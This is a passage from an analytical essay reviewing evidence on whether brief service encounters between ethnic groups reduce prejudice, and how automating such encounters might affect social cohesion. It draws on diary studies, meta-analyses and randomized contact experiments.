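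Neither study shows that people spoke to each other. Moro and colleagues could not distinguish strangers chatting in a coffee shop from a service worker selling something to a banker. Because they had too few recorded cases of people being in the same place at the same time, they estimated exposure from the groups that used each place over the whole six months. Two people who visited the same supermarket on different days would therefore add to each other's exposure.

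Other researchers have found people from different groups sharing beaches, classrooms and shopping centres while keeping to their own group. Marinucci, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Desegregating spaces*, tested the connection between proximity and interaction more directly. They gave phones with a logging app to 15 teenagers in Belfast, which is divided between Catholics and Protestants, and 30 in Bradford, which is divided between White, Asian and Black residents. The teenagers, aged 16 and 17, were asked to log every social interaction over six days, and the researchers used census data to find the make-up of the district where each took place.

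In Bradford, each additional percentage point of outgroup residents in a district raised the odds that an interaction there was with an outgroup member by 2.6 percent, so ten points raised them by about 29 percent. In Belfast the estimate was 1.4 percent per point, too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, so the cities may not differ. If they do, one possible explanation is that Belfast's history keeps Catholics and Protestants apart even where they live side by side.

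Labour statistics don't show whether people in a service encounter can tell which group the other person belongs to. In 35 of the 115 Belfast interactions, the data did not establish whether the other person was from the teenager's own group or the other one. A customer can't easily see a shop assistant's religion, and an encounter is unlikely to change what people think of the other group if nobody recognizes it as contact between groups.

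### What people count and what they record

Much of the positive contact between ethnic groups recorded in one British study happened while people were shopping or eating out. Schäfer, Kauff and colleagues (2021), in *Does negative contact undermine attempts to improve intergroup relations*, asked 780 White and 605 Asian Britons in ethnically mixed areas to keep a diary for 13 days. On days with positive or negative contact with the other group, participants described it in a few keywords, which coders sorted by place. White participants mentioned shopping and eating out most often, in 39 percent of the places they named for positive contact, compared with 30 percent for work. Asian participants mentioned work most often, at 36 percent, with shopping and eating out at 34 percent.

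This is the best evidence that service settings matter for contact between groups. It probably overstates the role of staff, because the category also includes talking to another customer or having lunch with a friend. But the diary recorded only contact that people felt was good or bad, which leaves out the many transactions that were neither. Most of the positive contact was slight. Small talk, which included brief greetings, was by far the most common kind in both groups.

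Participants also reported unusually positive contact in shops. White participants named shops 464 times for positive contact and 26 times for negative contact, a ratio of about 18 to 1. In streets, parks and buses the ratio was between 4 and 5 to 1. For Asian participants the ratio in shops was 12 to 1. The hostility that self-checkout attendants described to Moradi and colleagues is therefore not typical of what customers remember, though cashiers serve hundreds of people a week and have far more chances to meet a rude one.

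Many people would not record a checkout encounter in such a diary. In *Variations in subjective definitions of everyday situations as intergroup contact*, 498 British adults rated 67 situations involving a non-British person on a scale from 0 (not contact at all) to 6 (very much contact). Situations such as being served in a shop, buying a train ticket or ordering a drink averaged 2.42, compared with 4.99 for situations such as having lunch together or chatting with a friend. Ratings of the service situations spanned the whole scale. People who counted more situations as contact also reported slightly more contact.

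In an interview for the same study, a South Korean woman first said that going shopping was not contact, then thought of a small vegetable shop where the staff asked how she was, and decided that this did count. She said that in the big chains, people say hello but don't really talk. If others feel as she does, supermarkets have automated mostly the encounters that customers valued least as contact.

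Logging each meeting in an app soon afterwards reduces memory errors, since few people can recall at the end of a month how often a shop assistant served them. In *Contact Logger*, Keil, Koschate and Levine (2020) tested such an app on 12 people, who spent about a week logging every contact with someone at or near retirement age. Service clerks accounted for 10 of the 107 contacts, or 9 percent. Marinucci and colleagues used a version of the app with teenagers, who logged interactions with people of any group, and found similar shares of 5 percent in Belfast and 9 percent in Bradford.

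These samples are large enough to show that such encounters are a minor part of what people log, but too small to give a precise share. The Belfast share rests on about six of 115 interactions. If all the interactions were independent, the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent in Belfast and from about 6 to 13 percent in Bradford. The real ranges are wider, because one teenager who buys lunch at the same café every day can move the total. Teenagers also shop less than the adults who run households. The participants logged only two or three interactions per day of data, which is implausibly few for young people at school or college. They must have left out many, and the briefest seem the most likely to be missing.

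Some of the teenagers served customers themselves. Customers and colleagues, counted as one category, made up 12 percent of interactions in both cities, a larger share than service clerks. When a shop automates, its workers also lose contact with the public, and each of them loses far more encounters than any one customer does.

### One shopper's week

The table combines these estimates for an imagined non-Hispanic white American shopper who has ten service encounters with human workers in a week. The number and type of encounters are assumptions. The chance that the worker belongs to another ethnic group is calculated from the labour statistics in the same way as the upper limit for cashiers above, except that the 55 percent for the ride-hailing driver is a guess. The last column assumes that machines replace the worker in half of the encounters at tills, at counters, in cars and on the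 phone, and in none of the others.

| Worker | Encounters a week | Chance of another ethnic group | Outgroup encounters | Outgroup encounters lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashier | 3 | 56% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Café or fast-food counter worker | 3 | 54% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Waiter | 1 | 52% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Courier | 1 | 59% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ride-hailing driver | 1 | 55% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Customer service agent, by phone | 1 | 51% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
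| Total | 10 | | 5.5 | 2.2 |

The shopper starts with five or six outgroup encounters a week and loses about two, or 40 percent. About three quarters of the loss comes from tills and counters, where most of the technology predates current AI. Robotaxis remove about one outgroup encounter a month, though a ride lasts much longer than a purchase.

Segregation would reduce the number of outgroup encounters. A shopper who lives and shops in a district where workers are half as likely to come from another group would start with fewer than three a week and lose about one. The share lost would still be 40 percent, because it depends only on which encounters machines replace.

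The loss looks smaller as a share of all a person's contact with other groups, including colleagues, neighbours and friends. If shopping and eating out supply 39 percent of this contact, as they did for Schäfer's White participants, losing 40 percent of that part would reduce the total by about 16 percent. If service clerks supply 5 percent, as in the Belfast logs, the total would fall by about 2 percent. The first estimate is probably too high because it counts meals with friends as service encounters, and the second is probably too low because people forget to log brief purchases.

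## What surveys and company records show about customers and staff

Losing a few encounters a week would weaken cohesion only if such encounters had been keeping prejudice down. The best-known evidence that contact reduces prejudice is the correlation of −0.21 that Pettigrew and Tropp found between the two. The studies they reviewed covered about 250,000 people in 38 countries, and in 94 percent of the samples, people who had more contact with an outgroup were less prejudiced against it. They sorted the studies by setting, with categories for schools, workplaces, housing and travel but none for shops. Most of the studies also could not show whether contact had changed attitudes.

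### What a correlation can hide

Surveys and field studies made up 71 percent of the collection, and true experiments only 5 percent. The rest were quasi-experiments, which compare groups that researchers did not form at random. In a typical survey, people recalled how much contact they had with a group and then said what they thought of it. Their answers may partly reflect *self-selection*, meaning that some people seek out other groups and others avoid them.

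Self-selection alone could produce a correlation of this size. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people are prejudiced and that contact changes nobody's attitude. If 60 percent of the unprejudiced people and 40 percent of the prejudiced ones have regular contact with the outgroup, then 200 of the 500 people with contact are prejudiced, compared with 300 of the 500 without it. The correlation between contact and prejudice is then −0.20.

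Pettigrew and Tropp tested whether self-selection explained the correlation by comparing studies according to how much choice participants had. The correlation was strongest in the 116 samples with no choice, at −0.28, compared with −0.19 in samples with some choice and −0.22 in samples with full choice. If self-selection were the explanation, the correlation should have been weaker where people could not avoid the contact. The no-choice studies also tended to be more rigorous, and once Pettigrew and Tropp adjusted for research quality, the amount of choice made no difference.

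This is reasonable evidence that self-selection doesn't explain everything, but the studies differed in much besides choice. People in an organized contact programme may have no say in whom they meet, like passengers whose driver is picked by an app, but comparing these studies gives no reason to expect the same effect on both groups. Other researchers have used statistical models to estimate both directions of influence from a single survey. They found that prejudiced people do avoid contact, but that contact generally influences prejudice more than prejudice influences contact. These estimates depend on assumptions about which factors affect contact but not prejudice.

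The true experiments, in which random assignment rules out self-selection, gave a stronger average correlation, −0.34. However, only nine of the 36 experimental samples concerned racial or ethnic groups, and their average was −0.22 (uncertainty range −0.34 to −0.09). The later review *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* found the evidence "much more equivocal".

Journals may also have preferred studies in which contact reduced prejudice. Most of Pettigrew and Tropp's tests for this suggested little bias, and unpublished studies showed a slightly stronger average correlation than published ones, −0.24 against −0.21. But one test, which estimated how many small studies with weak results were missing, cut the overall correlation to about −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. In the 118 samples that compared separate groups and had strong controls, the same test left a correlation of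 about −0.11. Because the results vary this much, the size of the average correlation is less certain than its direction.

Agar's argument requires that the effect of contact extend from the people someone meets to their whole group, and the review offers more support on this point. Contact had almost the same correlation with prejudice against the whole outgroup (−0.21) as with prejudice against the people met (−0.23). Self-selection complicates this result too, because someone who already thinks well of Somalis is likely to think well of the Somali driver they meet.

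### Tourists, employers and bargain hunters

Two results in the review come closer to service encounters, and both are weak. One is for tourism and travel, where much of the contact with local people is with staff in hotels, taxis and restaurants. This contact had a correlation of −0.11 with prejudice, the weakest for any setting, though it rests on only 13 samples. By the conversion formula given earlier, this is about 0.23σ, roughly half the average for all contact.

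The other result comes from a 1990 study of white, Afrikaans-speaking housewives in rural South Africa, near the end of apartheid. Those who had close contact with their African domestic workers held more favourable attitudes toward Africans in general, with a correlation of −0.09, or about 0.18σ. Pettigrew and Tropp cite the study because the arrangement sharply violated Allport's conditions, but the small correlation matters more for service encounters. A domestic worker spends far more time with her employer than a cashier spends with a customer, yet the difference in attitudes was slight. Some of that difference may also exist because friendlier employers allowed closer relationships.

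The reviewers' explanation of why contact works makes it more plausible that brief encounters help. They suggest that people tend to warm to faces they see repeatedly, and that this warmth can extend to similar strangers. If so, a shopper could warm to a cashier through many visits, without sharing a goal. But the reviewers' data don't test this idea for people who merely see each other, because they left out studies that inferred contact from living nearby.

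In *Economic contact in service encounters between groups in protracted conflict*, Kushnirovich and Lissitsa (2022) surveyed 402 people online in Israel about encounters between majority customers and ethnic-minority service providers. Customers who thought the service was good value, or that they had got a good deal, enjoyed it, and those who enjoyed it more had better attitudes toward the minority as a whole. Customers who rated the value highly also used such services more often, probably because they came back.

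This is some of the most direct evidence for Agar's claim, and it comes from a society where the two groups have long been in conflict. But it is a survey, so attitudes may have shaped the ratings. Someone who resents a minority may well judge its shops to be poor value, or never enter them.

The result also suggests a different mechanism from Agar's, since these customers' pleasure came from getting a bargain. If the bargain is what matters, a minority-owned shop could replace its cashiers with machines and keep most of the benefit, as long as it kept its prices. A delivery app that hides the seller could eliminate the benefit, because customers would no longer know whom to credit for the bargain.

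### Complaints about Swiss mail carriers

Company records show how customers behave, which their own accounts of their attitudes may not reveal. Dwertmann and Kunze (2020), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, obtained records on 14,327 employees in 1,108 units of a large Swiss logistics firm. They analysed the 737 units that dealt directly with customers and had complete data. Most of the mail carriers keep the same route for years, sometimes decades, so they meet the same customers repeatedly, though briefly.

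The researchers compared each unit's complaint rate over a year with the share of its staff, and the share of residents in the postal area it served, who were not Swiss citizens. On average, 10 percent of staff and 21 percent of residents were not citizens, and there were about two complaints per 10,000 deliveries. Customers complained about late or damaged mail, rudeness and parcels left at the door. The firm also posts test parcels to check each unit's speed and accuracy, so the researchers could compare units that gave similar service.

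They fitted an equation of this form, along with 16 control variables:

complaints = b₀ + b₁S + b₂C + b₃SC + b₄S² + b₅C²

S and C are the immigrant shares of staff and customers, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The important term is their product, SC, which is positive when both shares are on the same side of average and negative otherwise. Its coefficient, b₃, was about −0.15, and the other coefficients for S and C were close to zero. A unit with staff one standard deviation above average (about 21 percent immigrants) and customers one below (about 10 percent) has SC = −1, which adds 0.15 to its complaint measure. A unit with both shares one standard deviation above average has SC = +1, which subtracts 0.15. The gap of 0.30 is about 0.3 standard deviations of the logarithm of complaints.

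Mismatched units therefore drew more complaints for similar service, although the increase was only just statistically significant. Units with many immigrant carriers did not receive more complaints overall. Dwertmann and Kunze had expected a larger increase where Swiss customers met immigrant carriers, but it was about the same where immigrant customers met mostly Swiss carriers. Units with more complaints also lost slightly more staff the following year.

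These figures cover whole units and postal areas, so they don't show which customers complained about which carriers. To test the idea on individuals, the researchers asked 262 people in Britain to imagine that an important package had arrived late and damaged, then played each of them a recorded excuse from a male carrier with an English, Polish or Italian accent. Immigrants liked the carriers with foreign accents better, by about half a point on a five-point scale, and people who liked the carrier more were less inclined to complain. British citizens rated the foreign accents slightly lower, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment therefore supports the idea that immigrants favour other immigrants, but gives little evidence that natives penalize them.

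The Swiss results are mixed evidence for Agar's argument. They suggest that people notice a service worker's background during a short exchange, so these encounters can count as contact between groups. But customers seem to judge workers from another group a little more harshly, even when the same person has brought the mail for years. The study measured complaints rather than prejudice, and it cannot show whether those customers would have been more hostile without that contact. Nearly all deliveries also passed without a complaint.

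### Conversations at Dutch front doors

Tanaka (2023), in *Hidden Sources of Anti-Muslim Attitudes*, surveyed residents of a wealthy, mostly native Dutch village near Amsterdam before and after students visited them. In 2018, two pairs of female students went door to door on two streets with a petition about the shortage of rural students at Dutch universities. One pair was white, and the other had Middle Eastern backgrounds and wore headscarves. Tanaka expected conversations with the Muslim students to improve attitudes toward Muslims, and chose a topic unrelated to immigration so that residents would see that the visitors cared about the country.

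Attitudes got worse among residents who talked to the Muslim students, as measured by 13 statements such as "Muslims who wear a headscarf do not adjust to our society". These residents also rated social cohesion lower. The students and an independent observer had described the conversations with both pairs as equally positive and smooth, so a conversation may seem pleasant to others and still leave a resident with a worse impression. Neighbours who did not talk to the Muslim students showed no change, which does not support the idea that exposure alone does harm.

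This result deserves little weight on its own. Tanaka invited 2,965 households, but only 137 people completed both surveys, and the effect concerns the few of them who spoke to the Muslim students. Each pair of students visited one street, and the pairs were not randomly assigned to streets, so other differences between the streets could have affected the result. Residents opened the door at 30 of 62 homes on the Muslim students' street and at 40 of 57 on the other. Some of those who didn't answer may have seen the students and decided not to, or may have been away. Attitudes toward Muslims also worsened somewhat after visits from the white students, though not by a statistically significant amount, and Tanaka suggests that a petition about diversity may itself have annoyed residents.

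A follow-up survey offers one explanation for the worse attitudes. Tanaka showed 452 Dutch people photographs of the students with and without a headscarf. Respondents thought women with Arabic features or a headscarf fitted less well into the Netherlands, and they were less willing to grant these women a residence permit. The headscarf had the larger effect. A smile made the women seem friendlier, more reliable and better suited to the country, but did not make respondents more willing to grant the permit.

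The Dutch canvassers also differed from service workers in that they interrupted people at home to ask for something, while a cashier helps customers get what they came for. If the pleasure of a good deal improves attitudes, as the Israeli survey suggests, an unwanted request might well worsen them. The photographs are relevant to both kinds of encounter, because customers can also see a headscarf before anyone speaks.

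### How common bad encounters are, and how much they matter

Early research on contact focused on friendly encounters and programmes designed to go well. Everyday contact also includes insults, arguments and bad service, which researchers call *negative contact*. In the British diary study, good encounters in shops far outnumbered bad ones, but even if bad encounters are rare, most people eventually have one.

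*Taking the Good with the Bad* (Herda 2023) uses a 2016 face-to-face survey of 2,946 German citizens who had contact with foreigners living in the country. About 70 percent reported at least some negative experiences, but only 10.5 percent had them often or very often, while 72 percent had positive experiences that frequently. The questions covered contact of every kind, including with colleagues and friends, so the results don't show how much of the negative contact involved service workers.

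A bad experience may also matter more than a good one. *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact* (Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) combined 238 samples totalling 152,985 people. On average, positive contact correlated with prejudice at −0.23 and negative contact at +0.39. These figures use the clearest measure in each sample, with ties going to measures of negative contact. Across all 936 measured relationships, negative contact still had the stronger association, but the gap narrowed to −0.29 against +0.37. About 85 percent of the samples came from surveys taken at a single point in time, so self-selection is a problem here too. Prejudiced people may also remember more encounters as bad, or provoke bad ones.

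Herda found no such imbalance in Germany. On a seven-point scale of anti-immigrant sentiment, each step up in the frequency of positive contact went with a score 0.31 points lower, and each step up in negative contact with a score 0.23 points higher. The uncertainty ranges overlapped. If these associations are causal and automation reduced someone's positive and negative contact by one step each, anti-immigrant sentiment would rise by 0.31 − 0.23 = 0.08 points, or about 0.05 standard deviations, because the person would lose the benefit of the good encounters but also escape the harm of the bad ones. The loss would be larger if automation removed mostly pleasant encounters, which is plausible for shops given the 18-to-1 ratio in the British diaries.

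Good encounters may also reduce the effect of bad ones. Among Germans who never had positive contact, each step up in negative contact went with a score 0.39 points higher, compared with 0.16 points among those who had positive contact very often. If friendly exchanges with immigrant cashiers help a shopper treat a quarrel with an immigrant neighbour as an exception, then without the cashiers, the quarrel would do more to shape the shopper's view of immigrants. But Herda describes an experiment with 17 rounds of a cooperation game in which a bad partner did the most damage to people who had previously met good ones.

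Paolini and colleagues found a stronger negativity bias in informal contact with people the participants didn't know well, in contact with low-status groups, and when people were free to avoid further contact. Service encounters have several of these features. Paolini and colleagues explain the effect of choice by proposing that people who have a good experience with a group seek more contact and form a varied picture of it, while those who have a bad one stay away and never correct their impression. Customers usually have this freedom and workers usually don't, so a single bad encounter should affect customers' attitudes more.

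If that explanation is right, contact that customers can't choose has a benefit Agar doesn't mention. A ride-hailing passenger who has one unpleasant trip with a Somali driver will probably get other Somali drivers later, and most of those trips will go well. If the passenger can switch to a robotaxi after the bad trip, they may never take the later ones. Automation could then harm attitudes by making it easier to keep a bad first impression, even if ordinary pleasant encounters do little good.

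## What randomized experiments on arranged contact show

Random assignment avoids the self-selection that makes surveys of contact hard to interpret. When a researcher draws lots to decide which players join a mixed football team and which join a team from their own group, the two sets of players start out about equally prejudiced, so any later difference comes from the team or from chance. Economists and political scientists have run dozens of such experiments in the past decade, in sports leagues, schools, barracks and factories. Contact usually helps, but estimates of how much vary several-fold depending on which experiments a review includes.

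### Why the average keeps changing

In 2019 Paluck, Green and Green found only 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day later. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39σ, close to the 0.43σ that Pettigrew and Tropp's correlation implies. An effect of 0.39σ would move opinion on an evenly split yes/no question by about 20 percentage points. But the larger experiments found weaker effects than the smaller ones, which often means that published results overstate the effect.

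To see why, suppose contact really reduces prejudice by 0.1σ. An experiment with 50 people in each group has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error, of √(2/50) = 0.2σ. By convention, a result is statistically significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 0.39σ. The experiment can therefore reach significance only if it overestimates the effect at least about fourfold. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.045σ, and an estimate of 0.09σ is enough. If journals prefer significant results and researchers don't write up the others (*publication bias*), most of the small experiments that get published will exaggerate the effect.

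Paluck and colleagues fitted a line to their estimates:

effect = −0.014 + 2.09 × standard error

The line predicts an effect of 0.40σ for an experiment with a standard error of 0.2. For an infinitely large experiment, which would have a standard error of zero, it predicts −0.014σ, or practically no effect. The uncertainty range for the second estimate runs from −0.46σ to 0.43σ, so we can conclude little from the line alone. However, the three experiments with a *pre-analysis plan*, a detailed plan that researchers register before they run the experiment, had an average effect of only 0.016σ, compared with 0.45σ for the others.

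A plan also limits *p-hacking*, the practice of trying different outcomes, control variables or subgroups until something reaches significance. Suppose contact had no effect and a researcher measured ten unrelated outcomes. The chance that at least one would look significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, and the researcher might write a paper about that one in good faith. When many researchers do this, an unusual number of published results only just pass the threshold.

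Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, tried to avoid both problems by starting from registrations instead of papers. He searched three public registries for experiments registered by the end of 2023 and narrowed 2,483 entries to 53 that randomized contact between real groups. He found results for 41 of them, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries, and used only the outcomes that the researchers had named in advance as primary. Some of the 12 experiments without results may have had disappointing findings. But among the 41, less precise experiments did not report larger effects, and results did not cluster just above the significance threshold.

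Lowe's average effect of 0.08σ, or 4 percentage points on an evenly split question, comes from 25 experiments that allowed what he calls a *clean* comparison. Everyone in these comparisons gets similar social contact, but only some get it with the outgroup. For example, some people play on mixed-caste cricket teams and others on single-caste teams. The average was 0.13σ in the 22 experiments where he could compare people who had outgroup contact with people who took no part in anything. He calls this comparison *bundled* because the contact often came with extras such as job training.

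Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, also included unregistered experiments, and the average effect went back up, to 0.29σ. His review covers 209 outcomes from 61 papers with more than 30,000 participants, all of whom met in person. The average is 0.15σ in the 24 registered papers and 0.38σ in the 37 unregistered ones. Results also cluster just above the significance threshold.

Clochard tried to correct for these biases statistically. One method fits the model

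d = β + √(SE² + τ²) × (α + ε)

where d is a study's estimate, SE its standard error and ε chance. τ measures how much the true effect varies between studies, and α how far imprecise studies lean towards large effects. For an infinitely precise study SE is zero, and the expected result is β + ατ, which comes to 0.24σ. True effects vary so much in this literature that τ is far larger than a typical standard error, so removing SE barely changes the square root. That is one reason why the correction is so much milder than the one implied by Paluck and colleagues' straight line. The other method assumes that p-hacking affects only significant results in contact's favour. It sets those aside and reconstructs the whole distribution from the remaining results, which gives a deliberately conservative 0.17σ (range 0.08σ to 0.43σ).

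| Review | Experiments counted | Average effect (σ) | Percentage points on an evenly split question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paluck, Green and Green | All 27 | 0.39 | 19.5 |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 3 with a pre-analysis plan | 0.016 | 0.8 |
| Lowe | 25 preregistered, clean comparison | 0.08 | 4 |
| Lowe | 22 preregistered, bundled comparison | 0.13 | 6.5 |
| Clochard | All 61 papers | 0.29 | 14.5 |
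| Clochard | 24 registered papers | 0.15 | 7.5 |

The registered experiments deserve the most weight, and both recent reviews estimate their average effect at about 0.1σ to 0.15σ. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which outcomes to count. Lowe counted only outcomes named in advance, while Clochard counted all the main outcomes in each paper. When Lowe applied his own rules to 13 studies from an earlier version of Clochard's review, the average fell from 0.12σ to 0.04σ.

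Bias may not explain the whole gap between registered and unregistered work, because older research relied heavily on American students. Clochard finds an average effect of 0.42σ for students and other young adults and 0.16σ for the general adult population. If students are easier to influence, the older results could be accurate for them. The lower figure is the better guide here because service customers are mostly ordinary adults. Nine of the papers Clochard covers concern prejudice against immigrants, the group Agar has most in mind, and their average effect is 0.12σ, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. Lowe's 41 experiments include none on race relations in the United States.

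Effects also vary widely around the average. Lowe estimates that the true effect of a new contact experiment would have a 95 percent chance of lying between about −0.2σ and 0.35σ, and about a three in four chance of being positive. Negative effects can occur even in settings that aren't hostile. At youth camps in West Bengal, India, that Lowe helped to study, boys on teams with more members of the other religion became 0.22σ less willing to play with a stranger from that religion, mainly because of the Hindu boys. Yet Hindu campers overall scored 0.15σ better on a combined index than Hindu boys who had not gone to camp, and friendships across religions lasted at least a year.

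### From teammates to strangers

To test for the generalization that Agar's argument needs, Lowe compared two kinds of outcome within the same experiment. Some could include the people met, such as a participant's number of outgroup friends, while others concerned the whole outgroup, such as warmth towards immigrants. The effects on the second kind were 0.14σ to 0.20σ smaller, which is a large gap given that effects on the first kind averaged only 0.12σ in the clean comparisons. The finding is tentative because only six clean and six bundled experiments had both kinds of outcome. It also doesn't mean that the overall figure of 0.08σ should be reduced further, because 85 percent of the effects behind that figure already concern the whole outgroup.

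*Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) is the best-known example. Mousa recruited 42 amateur teams of Christians in northern Iraq whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. Many Christians in the region believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. Mousa ran two-month leagues and gave each team three extra players, choosing at random which teams received Christians and which received Muslims, who had also fled the Islamic State.

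Playing on mixed teams changed how Christians behaved towards Muslims in football. Christians with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely to say they would join a mixed team the next season, and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim on another team to win a sportsmanship prize. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims. Some of this came from new contact rather than from existing teammates staying together, since 15 percent of the mixed teams had recruited more Muslim players from other teams or the neighbourhood.

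Mousa found no detectable change in behaviour away from football. Every player received an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes' drive away, and an invitation to a mixed dinner and dance. Players could also donate their $1 survey payment either to a Christian organization or to one that helps both communities. There was no detectable difference between players from mixed teams and the others in how often they used the voucher, attended the dinner or chose the organization that helps both communities. Players from mixed teams were also no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours, and they blamed Muslim civilians no less for Christian suffering. However, they agreed more, by 0.43 standard deviations, with statements about national unity, such as that dividing Iraq into ethnic and religious groups is arbitrary.

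The voucher result is relevant to service encounters because it measured willingness to become a customer of the other group. Two months of playing alongside Muslims did not noticeably increase that willingness. Mousa acknowledges that this may be partly because a trip to Mosul takes more time, money and courage than a vote for a sportsmanship prize. In an exploratory analysis, players on mixed teams that reached the final did become more tolerant of Muslim strangers, which suggests that after a war, contact may have to go exceptionally well before its effects extend to strangers.

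Lowe's own experiment, *Types of Contact* (2021), found somewhat more generalization among Indian cricketers. He randomly assigned men from different castes to mixed teams, single-caste teams or no team. Having teammates from other castes led to more friendships between castes, more efficient trade and less favouritism towards a player's own caste. Men whose teammates all came from other castes picked about 50 percent more players from other castes for a future match. They also traded with and befriended men from other castes outside their team, but these effects were weaker. All the effects were within the villagers' own social network, so the experiment does not show a change in attitudes towards a caste as a whole.

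Clochard reports that contact works for both kinds of outcome, with average effects of 0.30σ on outcomes about the whole outgroup and 0.23σ on outcomes about the people met, though the uncertainty range for the second just includes zero. These averages come mostly from different experiments, so they don't necessarily contradict Lowe. When Clochard tested the difference directly, the effect on the whole outgroup was 0.02σ smaller, with a standard error of 0.14σ. The uncertainty range for that difference runs from 0.29σ smaller to 0.25σ larger, which includes Lowe's estimate.

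Brief meetings with many members of a group may change beliefs about that group more than long acquaintance with one member. Lowe describes an experiment he ran with Chakraborty and two colleagues, in which Hindus worked for six days with either the same Muslim or a different Muslim each day. Those who kept one partner formed stronger social and economic ties. Only those who met several Muslims changed their beliefs about Muslims in general, perhaps because one pleasant colleague is easy to dismiss as an exception. Neither arrangement changed how they behaved towards Muslims in general.

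Service encounters bring people into contact with many members of a group, but seldom with the same one for long. On this evidence, they are poorly suited to forming friendships but might be fairly well suited to correcting beliefs. However, a day of working together involves much more contact than a purchase does.

### Tests of Allport's conditions

Comparisons across experiments give little sign that contact works better when it meets Allport's conditions. Lowe found slightly smaller effects in the 14 clean in-person experiments that met all four conditions than in the full set. Of those 14, the ones that also lasted at least four hours averaged about 0.05σ. But most researchers design their experiments to meet most or all of the conditions, so these comparisons include almost no contact of the kind Allport thought useless or harmful.

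Experiments that deliberately vary one condition give different results. The cricket leagues assigned both teammates and opponents at random. *Types of Contact* reports that playing with men of other castes improved relations, while playing against them generally reduced interaction between castes, although the estimates for opponents are imprecise. Common goals therefore seem to help. Lowe also paid some teams for joint performance, so teammates gained from cooperating, and others for individual performance, so teammates competed with one another. Mixed teams had similar benefits under both schemes.

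Ghosh (2025), in *Religious Divisions and Production Technology*, randomly assigned Hindu and Muslim workers at a factory in West Bengal to mixed or single-religion teams. Some teams did tasks that required continuous coordination, such as assembly-line work, while others did tasks that each worker could mostly do alone. In the coordinated tasks, where workers had to sort out friction with one another, mixed teams were less productive at first, but the gap closed within four months. In the other tasks, mixed and single-religion teams were equally productive. According to Lowe, mixing tended to improve Hindus' attitudes only in the coordinated tasks.

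Customers and cashiers barely depend on each other, so a checkout is much closer to the uncoordinated tasks. If Ghosh's result carries over, ordinary purchases do little to improve attitudes, even when the same customer and cashier meet for years. A long taxi ride might do more if the driver and passenger have to work together to deal with a wrong address and a closed road.

Greene and colleagues tested the effect of equal status in Mexico by randomly assigning people to a control group or to a ten-minute online task with a supporter of a rival party. Lowe explains that the pairs answered trivia questions and discussed whether citizens care more about friendship or professional success. The researchers told some pairs that both partners' answers would count equally towards their reward, and others that only one partner's would. Both kinds of pair behaved more tolerantly towards the other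 party straight afterwards, but only the effect of equal contact remained three weeks later.

This result matters for service encounters because the customer usually has more power than the worker. Unequal contact seems able to produce goodwill, but the goodwill doesn't last. If so, frequent shopping could keep renewing it, and attitudes might slip back within weeks of a machine replacing the cashier. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from a single short online task.

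Clochard also had online participants read descriptions of the experiments in all 61 papers and rate from 0 to 100 how well each met every condition. Equal status had no clear relationship with effect size. Experiments with more pleasant encounters tended to have larger effects, while those that scored ten points higher on common goals tended to have effects about 0.1σ smaller. This could still be consistent with the cricket result, because no experiment scored below 43 on common goals, whereas playing against someone would presumably score near zero. Clochard suggests that common goals may help when they replace open rivalry but stop helping once contact is already fairly cooperative. When he rated the papers himself, or had ChatGPT do it, the negative relationship between common goals and effect size was too weak to distinguish from chance.

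### Hundreds of hours with little change

Even long contact may not reduce discrimination. In *Rearranging the Desk Chairs*, Elwert, Keller and Kotsadam (2023) randomized seating within classrooms for 2,395 students in 39 Hungarian schools, where the main minority was the Roma. Lowe estimates that neighbours spent about 180 hours side by side. Sitting closer to students of the other ethnic group did not change how much students discriminated against the minority, and neither did the ethnic mix of their year group. A larger share of Roma students in the year group did lead to more friendships between ethnic groups. The paper concludes that contact may neither increase nor reduce discrimination in many everyday settings.

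The sample was large, so chance probably doesn't explain this null result. The result also counts against fears that proximity alone creates hostility, at least among children who share a classroom every day. This experiment probably differs from the cricket leagues mainly in how little sharing a desk requires. Two pupils can sit together for months without choosing each other, winning anything together or even talking much, and customers and cashiers are in a similar position.

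Two experiments in the Norwegian military offered much more intense contact. Army recruits lived in randomly assigned rooms during an eight-week boot camp, where they had equal rank, shared duties and superiors who insisted on cooperation. Lowe considers this about as close to Allport's conditions as researchers could hope to get. Recruits who shared a room with members of ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but they did not become more likely to think immigrants make Norway a better place to live. Their views on separate welfare rules for immigrants did not change either. In the other experiment, men who lived with women held more egalitarian views about gender at the end of boot camp, but the difference had disappeared six months later.

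The first Norwegian result is partly encouraging for Agar. The recruits learned something about how their colleagues work by working alongside them, and customers also mostly see service workers at work, so Agar's engineer might come to respect the clerk's diligence. But in Norway that respect did not extend to broader judgments about immigration, and Agar's argument depends on it influencing votes.

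### Online contact

The strongest predictor of effect size in Lowe's review is whether people met online. Seven of the 41 experiments arranged online contact, and in six of those the participants only exchanged text messages. The effects of online contact were about 0.25σ larger than those of in-person contact, and the difference remained when Lowe adjusted for how long the contact lasted and how soon afterwards researchers measured the outcome. The online experiments raise the overall average to 0.08σ, so the average for in-person contact is lower.

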